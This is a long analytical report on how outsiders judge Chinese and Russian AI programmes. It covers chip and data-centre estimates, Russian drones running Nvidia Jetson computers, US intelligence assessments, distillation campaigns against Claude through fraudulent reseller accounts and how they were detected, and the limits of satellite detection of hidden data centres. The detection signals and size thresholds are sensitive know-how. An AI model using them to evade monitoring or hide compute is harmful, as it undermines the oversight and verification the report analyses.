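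Satellite images would do little to confirm the allocation. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 chips would draw about 23 MW, and Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites below 100 MW. DeepSeek could also spread the chips over several buildings.

### Research papers and careers

Papers about new models often name the chips their developers used. Billman reports in *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* that Epoch AI looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had used Western chips to train more than 90 percent of them. Such surveys are likely to become less reliable, because laboratories with smuggled chips have good reason not to name them, and laboratories that want to please Beijing have reason to advertise their use of Huawei's.

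Military journals show what Chinese specialists tell each other. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviews 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers worried that the PLA was behind the American military in developing and fielding AI, even though they saw the technology as a chance to catch up. Their worries help balance the confidence of official plans, but people who want a bigger research budget have a reason to stress how far behind they are. The articles are several years old, and newer material has been harder to get since April 2023, when CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign institutions from its dissertations and conference papers.

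Author lists also let outsiders trace where researchers trained. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution did this for the people named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. DeepSeek evidently did not depend on recruiting people with foreign experience. But a long author list doesn't show who had the important ideas, and researchers on secret projects may publish nothing.

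## Russia: evidence from the war in Ukraine and from published models

Russia has few large data centres to photograph and no frontier model to test, so the methods analysts use on China reveal much less about it. But Russia uses its newest weapons in Ukraine, and some of them land there nearly intact. Ukrainian examiners take them apart, read the markings on the chips and sometimes copy the software. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency (also called DIU in English), publishes the results on the War & Sanctions website, which listed more than 5,350 electronic components by January 2026.

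HUR is not a neutral source, because Ukraine is fighting Russia and wants its allies to tighten sanctions. When HUR announced in August 2026 that it had found an Nvidia computer in a Russian missile, it also called for more "sanctions pressure", according to Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*. Russian arms makers also like to advertise AI, so both sides have a reason to exaggerate what Russian weapons can do.

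Independent researchers mostly start from the same Ukrainian finds. The most detailed study is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It also draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts.

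### What examiners found in the drones

Most of the finds involve the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that costs a few hundred dollars. It can run a neural network that recognises objects in video. Because the computer is on board, the drone can do this without a jammable radio link to a distant server.

The V2U, one of the drones with this computer, carries a warhead of up to three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. HUR said that it can "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Its Jetson sits on a circuit board from the Chinese company Leetop. HUR called the board an A203, but CSIS and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called it an A603. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module and probably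 navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reported that the V2U also had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. A person may therefore have been able to steer it. But the V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other outside link, according to CSIS. CSIS also reports that the drone runs YOLOv5, a widely used object-recognition program, and concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

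CSIS's evidence from the drones' behaviour is weaker. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. But V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so an operator could have redirected the group in May. CSIS also suggests that V2Us recognise one another by markings on their wings, but says this is an inference. According to Adevărul's *Dronele rusești, echipate cu procesoare americane Nvidia*, similar coloured circles were treated in a preliminary analysis in March 2026 as evidence that a Lancet, another Russian attack drone, might also fly in autonomous swarms, though painted circles are weak evidence for that.

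The Shahed-136 is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design, which Russia calls the Geran-2. HUR's entry for one variant, War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), lists a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) stated that the drone could now recognise and strike predefined targets. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* said only that the Jetson computer could make target recognition possible. The drone had a radio modem, which could have sent video to an operator. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Upgraded Shahed-136 Drone With Thermal Guidance*, Iran probably built the drone, so it may be better evidence of Iranian engineering than of Russian.

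The "E" version of the Geran-2 has a camera and a modem, but HUR says an operator flies it by hand in real time, Kyiv Post reported. Having this equipment therefore doesn't by itself show that a drone is autonomous.

The Nvidia computer that HUR announced in August 2026 came from the S-71M Monokhrom, a new cruise missile. HUR said only that the find "may indicate" the use of AI. The markings identify the module as a Jetson Orin NX, but reports disagree about when it was made. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) dates it to March 2025, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* to October 2025. Both dates are long after Western countries restricted such exports to Russia.

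### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence that Russian drones choose their own targets comes from Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station there, hit a neighbouring building and exploded, killing three people. Ukrainian officers and investigators told The New York Times that nobody had been steering it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's article, including their reasons.

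The drone was one of about six Molniyas, a cheap Russian type, flying together without sending radio signals. Molniyas from these attacks had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone picks its own targets. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* pointed out, it could be flying a preset route.

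The software is much stronger evidence. The computer's data was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they found terrain images and code showing which objects the system was trained to attack, including propane tanks. They said an operator sends the drone to a particular petrol station, where it looks for a tank.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The reporters photographed the computers in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins. The claim about target selection depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that, if the findings were correct, these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. CSIS's report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so it is doubtful that these were the first.

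Even if the Ukrainian account is right, the drone had limited autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argues that drones with machine learning still need general guidance from an operator, for example to identify a target. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the petrol station and trained the system on propane tanks. The drone apparently made only the last decision. It then failed to steer around a building.

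| Weapon | Main parts | Inferred function | Confidence that it chooses its own targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V2U, mid-2025 | Jetson Orin, camera, laser sensor, mobile modem | Search for and select targets | Low, because an operator could have used the modem |
| V2U, late 2025 | Jetson Orin, camera, laser sensor, no modem | The same, without an operator | Moderate |
| Shahed MS001, June 2025 | Jetson Orin Nano, infrared camera, radio modem | Recognise and strike preset targets | Low |
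| S-71M missile, August 2026 | Jetson Orin NX | Some use of AI | Very low |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Jetson Orin, camera, no antenna | Fly to a chosen site and pick a target there | Fairly high, if the experts read the code correctly |

### Whether the systems work in combat

To show that an autonomous drone works, analysts would need to know how many Russia launched, how many hit the right target, and how piloted drones did under the same jamming. Wreckage can't provide this information, because examiners mostly get drones that crashed or failed to explode, and a drone that hits its target usually destroys the evidence.

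According to CSIS, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets in September 2025. The first Molniyas cost about $300 each, and a Lancet about $50,000. Every mass-produced Molniya has a simple homing system. The operator locks onto a target, and if jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps steering towards the moving, high-contrast shape in its camera without identifying what it is. The number of launches suggests that commanders find the drone useful, but at $300 it could be worth using even if most miss.

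Some of the Russian industry's bigger claims have not held up. Kronshtadt, which makes large drones, has promoted software for controlling swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used it in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart Kronshtadt's Orion drone found none of the advanced computers it would need to run AI on board. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

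ZALA has reported that its Lancet drone hit fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked more like a human operator's than an algorithm's. Their assessment deserves more weight than most Ukrainian statements, since it makes a Russian weapon look less advanced. A Lancet operator has said that an AI feature called "Ira" can take over in the final approach, so the drone may still have some automatic guidance.

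### Parts, computing power and people

CSIS identified 705 components in HUR's database that could support AI in a drone. American companies made about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory, while Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of all the parts. CSIS included any processor that could in theory run AI, and assigned each part to the country where its maker is headquartered. A Jetson therefore counts as American, even though the board that carried one in a recovered drone was stamped "Made in China", according to Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*.

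Sanctions have not kept these small computers out of Russia. Nvidia says it doesn't sell them there and cannot track resales. Data-centre chips are harder to get, and Russia's official targets for computing capacity are small. According to CSIS, the national AI strategy aims to raise capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. CSIS doesn't give the precision, so the target could equal about 1,000 H100e with 16-bit numbers or about 15,000 with 32-bit numbers. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger.

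The target probably leaves out a lot of Russian hardware or is measured at a high numerical precision. CSIS cites reports from 2024 that Indian companies had shipped Russia servers with $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other components. If half of that value was in H100s at $30,000 each, this route alone supplied 5,000 of them, with five times the computing power of the 2030 target at 16-bit precision.

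According to CSIS, most Russian developers build applications on open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek, rather than training large models from scratch. This claim is about Russian developers in general and doesn't show that Sber's GigaChat or Yandex's models were built on open-weight models. Chatbot scores would be a poor guide to the capabilities of Russia's drones, because the drones run small image-recognition networks.

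T2COM (2025), a US Army paper, says that sanctions, capital flight and an exodus of IT specialists have held back Russia's military AI. The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, five times the 2022 figure, but new graduates won't quickly replace experienced engineers. T2COM also blames a military culture that resists innovation from below. The Molniya drone is a counterexample, since volunteers designed it in garage workshops and the state then paid for mass production.

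### Cooperation with China

Russian and Chinese officials have announced a lot of cooperation on AI. In February 2024 they said they had discussed its military use, and in January 2025 Putin told Sberbank to work more closely with Chinese partners. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *China and Russia* says that joint research, including on AI, has "intensified markedly". *Has the China-Russia Partnership Peaked?* (2026), from the Estonian research institute ICDS, also reports collaboration on military AI. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), part of the same institute's series on the China-Russia "alliance", is about China's own data centres and is not evidence of transfers to Russia.

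The documented transfers from China to Russia are mostly parts. Ukrainian examiners have found Chinese circuit boards, cameras, motors and batteries in Russian drones, and Ukrainian authorities say about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. China therefore matters more as a route for American chips than as a chipmaker. Huawei has cloud-computing agreements with Russian companies, though it isn't clear how much computing power they provide. Anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek, so Russian use of these models is not evidence of cooperation between the governments.

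Russian leaders have mixed feelings about this help. Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026) reports that they fear Chinese espionage and growing dependence on China, including in AI. The two governments also disagree about autonomous weapons. China has called for international limits, while Russia wants very few.

### Russia's plans and its actual progress

Putin said in April 2025 that whoever masters military AI first will have an advantage on the battlefield. In June he ordered that the next ten-year armament programme, which is secret, put AI into weapons on a large scale. In November he said that public administration, the security services and defence must use only Russian AI. This requirement will be hard to reconcile with building on Llama and Qwen, unless a foreign model with Russian modifications counts as Russian.

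In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and representatives of technology companies such as Yandex. A draft law published in March would require developers to train AI inside Russia but exempts defence and security. A draft drone strategy sets a target of 130,000 drones a year by 2030.

CSIS argues that Russia is not competing at the frontier but matters because it gets simple AI into weapons quickly. The evidence supports this for cheap drones. The Molniya first appeared in combat in May 2024 and was being launched thousands of times a month by September 2025, and Russia removed the V2U's modem within a few months. There is much less evidence for autonomous swarms or a self-sufficient Russian AI industry, and official plans for either are weak evidence until working systems appear. Russia's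 speed may come more from the war than from anything special about its AI programme, since Ukraine, too, is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

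## Intelligence agencies, company monitoring and the record of past estimates

American intelligence agencies intercept communications, recruit informants and break into foreign networks, so they might learn about a Chinese model months before its release. The public sees very little of what they know about Chinese AI.

### What American intelligence says in public

The main public document is the annual threat assessment, which U.S. intelligence agencies must by law submit to Congress. The latest edition has about a page on AI (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). The agencies call China the "most capable competitor" in AI and say that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. They say that China is driving AI adoption at home and abroad, helped by its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. They also say that it is trying harder to reduce its dependence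 on the United States in chips and AI.

The information on the agencies' page on AI can be learned from public sources. For example, China's State Council published its 2030 goal in 2017. The page gives no estimate of the American lead or of China's chips, names no Chinese company or model, and doesn't describe any sources.

It also gives no probability for its claims about Chinese AI, although the agencies give estimates on other subjects. They say that Beijing "probably" will keep trying to unify with Taiwan without a war, and they expect the number of missiles that can reach the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The 2025 edition said China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. The 2026 edition drops "almost certainly" without explaining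 whether the evidence changed or only the wording.

Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, repeated the main claim to the Senate on 18 March 2026 without offering evidence. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that AI was much more prominent in the new report than in the two previous editions, while discussion of its use in disinformation and election interference had almost disappeared. The choice of topics evidently depends on the government's priorities as well as the threats.

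News reports can make official claims sound more specific than they were. Defense One wrote that Gabbard described a "China-run" extortion operation that used an AI tool. In the official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she attributed it only to "cyber actors".

The agencies give policymakers more information in classified briefings, so the public can't tell whether the agencies know a great deal about Chinese laboratories or little more than what Epoch AI and CAISI publish.

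### How companies notice copying

American AI companies have published more detail than the agencies, because some Chinese laboratories use the companies' models. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the stronger model grade answers from the developer's model, and use the grades as rewards in training. Both methods require many requests, which the stronger model's owner can log.

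Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | How Anthropic identified it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to specific researchers |
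| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than 1 percent.

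Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request to analyse data looks harmless, so Anthropic looked for variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

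Other warning signs include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These patterns are good evidence of automated use but much weaker evidence of who is behind it or what they do with the answers, because a software firm that leaves coding agents running overnight could produce the same patterns.

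The attribution therefore depends on the request data, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic said it was making "the evidence available", but its post contains totals and descriptions rather than logs. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the logs, since they would show the laboratories how to avoid detection. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them.

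OpenAI reported similar behaviour in a memo to a House committee the same month. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The two companies' reports are more convincing together than either would be alone because the companies have separate logs, though both compete with DeepSeek.

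### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also made this accusation. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely" with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "critical core" of their development. They infer distillation's role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but don't explain how they reached their judgement about the government.

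Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but then the list doesn't show how DeepSeek made the original versions that caused such alarm. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone use it and build on it.

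The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the "true cost" of the copied data. DeepSeek would not have paid much for that data. At Claude Sonnet's 2025 list price of $15 per million output tokens, even ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000. The objection makes sense only if "true cost" includes what American companies spent to develop the models.

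Ten billion tokens would also be less than 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Copying could still matter, because a small number of good examples can have a large effect in the later stages of training. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports a fine-tuning stage with about 800,000 examples. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would be almost a fifth of that if DeepSeek used them this way, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the copied answers and comparing the two.

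The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Five weeks was long enough to affect the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on Kimi K3 before then.

Just Security, an American website on national security law, says it is clear that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The logs are much stronger evidence for this than for the agencies' claim about a "critical core". Anthropic was more careful, saying that the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

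### What China replied

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears".

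The ministry is right that American companies distil Chinese models. Nvidia, for example, has openly trained some of its own models on answers from R1. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows this, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones. The commerce ministry called some of the American companies' terms unfair, including their geographic restrictions, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. Even if the terms are unfair, that doesn't show that Chinese companies followed them. The American companies face a similar complaint from authors and artists, who are suing them for allegedly training on their work without permission, as Johnson noted on the news site CyberScoop.

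DeepSeek had given a narrower answer a year earlier, in exchanges with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model, V3, had probably picked up AI-written text from the web. This answer does not rule out other kinds of copying, or copying by later models.

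In September 2026, Anthropic also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. If so, anyone who tested either company's models through its website might have been measuring Claude. Testers can avoid this by downloading the weights and running the model themselves.

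### Does a steady lag show copying?

The capability gap has averaged about seven months since 2023, which may be a sign of dependence. A laboratory that learns from a rival's answers has to wait for the rival's model and will find it hard to get ahead. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited this average in testimony to Congress accusing Chinese companies of stealing American AI.

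But a country that copied nothing could show the same lag if it had less compute. Suppose that Chinese laboratories train with 1/k of the compute that American laboratories use, and that both multiply their compute by g every year. China then reaches today's American level after:

lag in years = ln k ÷ ln g

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of four to five each year. If the factor is 4.5, having half the leader's compute gives a lag of 5.5 months, and having a third gives 8.8 months. The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does. This very simple model ignores differences in chips and methods, but it produces the observed lag without any copying. Delayed access to published research and new chips could also produce that lag without copying.

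OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its o1 model from users in September 2024. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores in mathematics and programming, and explained how it had trained the model. Other researchers then reproduced the basic effect on small models. DeepSeek had evidently learned how to train a reasoning model, although o1 had already shown that it could be done. Hiding the reasoning is also an imperfect barrier, since Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers.

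Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in a memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Open models trail by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. This could be because copying produces shallow imitations, or because the models were trained on public test questions.

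The logs are therefore much better evidence of copying than of the lag. Copying probably shortens the lag in coding and tool use, the skills that the laboratories targeted most, but nobody has shown by how many months.

### What each side can see of the other

Besides company accounts and building permits, Chinese analysts can read American developers' system cards, which report on a model's tests and safeguards. Chinese officials pay attention to American models, and in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited Claude and GPT as examples of how AI can make it easier to find and exploit security flaws. But the models that American companies use only internally stay hidden unless the companies describe them.

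American companies' logs add to what analysts learn from downloaded Chinese models, because a laboratory's requests show what it is working on. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could see which skills MiniMax wanted and how it reacted to a new Claude model. The logs cover only laboratories that use American models, so they wouldn't include a military laboratory on a closed network.

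Stopping the copying also makes it harder to monitor, because a company that bans an account can no longer see what its owner is doing. The three agencies suggest giving suspected copiers altered answers, or sending their requests to a weaker model, without telling them. The company could then keep monitoring them, but if it suspected the wrong customer, it would be secretly selling that customer a worse product.

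Espionage can give China some of the information that American companies don't publish. CrowdStrike, a security firm that sells protection against hacking, reported that Chinese hackers accounted for more than 58 percent of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies, according to The Washington Times (2026). That figure doesn't show how many attacks succeeded or what the hackers took.

Thefts and breaches at AI companies can go undetected, or unknown to the public, for more than a year. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022. Google learned of it only in late 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The public learned of the breach from The New York Times more than a year later. Neither case involved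 the trained parameters of a frontier model. If a government stole those and used the model quietly, outsiders would have little reason to suspect it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND concluded that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to protect a model against the most capable states.

### Four earlier estimates

Governments have often had to judge a secret foreign programme from fragments. In four well-known cases, later evidence showed how wrong they had been:

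| Programme | Estimate at the time | Later finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German atomic bomb | Possibly several bombs by the end of 1943 | No bomb and no working reactor |
| Soviet long-range missiles | 50 to 200 by mid-1961 | About four launchers |
| Soviet biological weapons | Suspected violations, mainly at military sites | A huge programme, much of it in civilian institutes |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Chemical and biological weapons, and a revived nuclear programme | No stockpiles, and no nuclear programme since 1991 |

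**The German bomb.** German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the German army began a uranium project the next year. Many of the physicists who later worked on the American bomb had fled Europe and knew how good their former colleagues were. In August 1943, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller warned Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, that Germany might have enough material for several bombs by the end of the year.

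The German army handed over Germany's nuclear project in 1942 because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. In November 1944 Alsos, an American intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had done. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had managed in Chicago in December 1942. British intelligence had doubted since early 1944 that Germany had a large programme, partly because there was no sign of the factories it would need. The Americans were slower to accept the lack of evidence, because they had hidden a huge programme of their own.

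**The missile gap.** The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. A year later, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. By August 1960 the agencies disagreed about how many to expect in mid-1961. The Army and Navy estimated 50, the CIA 150, and the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, 200.

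That same month, the United States recovered the first film from a Corona spy satellite. In September 1961, after more satellite pictures and other reports, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the true number was about four. The agencies had based their estimates on how many missiles Soviet factories could make, but Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of the clumsy first model and wait for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev made the mistake easier to make by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

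**Soviet biological weapons.** In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that developed them. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, Matthew Meselson of Harvard, helped disprove it in 1994, when his team showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

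Satellites had photographed some of the buildings used by the Soviet biological weapons programme, but an anthrax factory can look much like a vaccine factory. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later said that about 60,000 people had worked in the whole programme.

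In October 2002, American intelligence agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left alone. They had "high confidence" that the weapons programmes were continuing. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

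Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence handled and American officials had hardly met. Experts in the US Department of Energy thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for rockets, but most of the agencies believed they were for enriching uranium. The agencies were also wary of underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme again, because inspectors had discovered in 1991 that it was more advanced than Western intelligence had believed.

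### What causes the errors, and where AI differs

Three of these four estimates were too high. But people remember all four because they were wrong, so they don't show how often intelligence estimates are wrong, or whether they tend to be too high or too low. They are more useful as evidence of what causes such errors.

The missile gap shows the danger of estimating output from capacity. An analyst could easily repeat this mistake with Huawei by looking only at SMIC's production lines and ignoring the shortage of fast memory. The resulting estimate of Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 would be too high by at least a factor of ten.

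A lack of evidence for a secret programme is hard to interpret. The Americans were too slow to believe that Germany had no large atomic bomb programme, whereas the Soviet Union was hiding a large biological weapons programme in Biopreparat. The cases differed partly because a bomb programme needed reactors or enrichment plants, which no one could find in Germany, while biological weapons needed only ordinary-looking laboratories. AI falls somewhere in between, since it is hard to hide a large data centre but easy to hide what it is used for.

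Surprise can also lead analysts to overestimate a rival the next time. US intelligence agencies missed much of Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, then overestimated them in 2002. DeepSeek surprised many Americans in January 2025, and they may now be too ready to believe the next report of a Chinese breakthrough.

The comparison with AI is weak in other ways. American analysts can download and test China's open-weight models, but in 1960 they could not obtain a Soviet missile to test. Once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, though, analysts could settle the argument by counting launchers. With AI, even inspectors with full access to a Chinese laboratory would have to decide which tests matter.

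There is also less time to correct mistakes about AI. The United States took about four years to discover that there was no missile gap, and nearly two decades to learn the scale of the Soviet biological programme. If the American lead in AI is six to eight months, the competition will have changed by the time a mistaken estimate is corrected, even if that takes only a year.

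## Finding a hidden programme and verifying an agreement

A government that suspects a rival of running a secret AI programme can search for it from outside or negotiate an agreement that lets inspectors in. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) considered both approaches for a hypothetical treaty that limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival.

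To enforce such a treaty, governments would have to keep monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and find any chips already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings.

### How small a data centre outsiders can find

Analysts recognise data centres in satellite pictures mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW, and sites that size usually have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual.

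A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records don't help much in finding sites this small either, because millions of businesses use about as much power.

| Size of site (H100e) | Power | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
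| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Looks like any small business | Practically impossible to find |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Very hard to find |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly detectable | Outsiders cannot rule it out |
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | No estimate | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but outsiders cannot rule it out |

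The numbers of data centres come from a 2023 estimate that probably missed many Chinese ones.

The 10 MW limit depends on one small experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program designed to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss all four one time in 16, so the true limit may be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have only this analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

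Finding a data centre somewhere in a country is also much harder than recognising one in a picture. If a program examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check by other means. Even Epoch AI's search misses obscure sites that nobody is trying to hide.

The limit in H100e also depends on the chips, since cooling equipment reveals only power. 10 MW would supply about 4,800 H100e at the compute per megawatt that Epoch estimates for Huawei's site at Horinger, and about 11,800 at that of Colossus 2. A secret Chinese programme would therefore be easier to find if it used Huawei's chips than if it got the same compute from the newest Nvidia chips.

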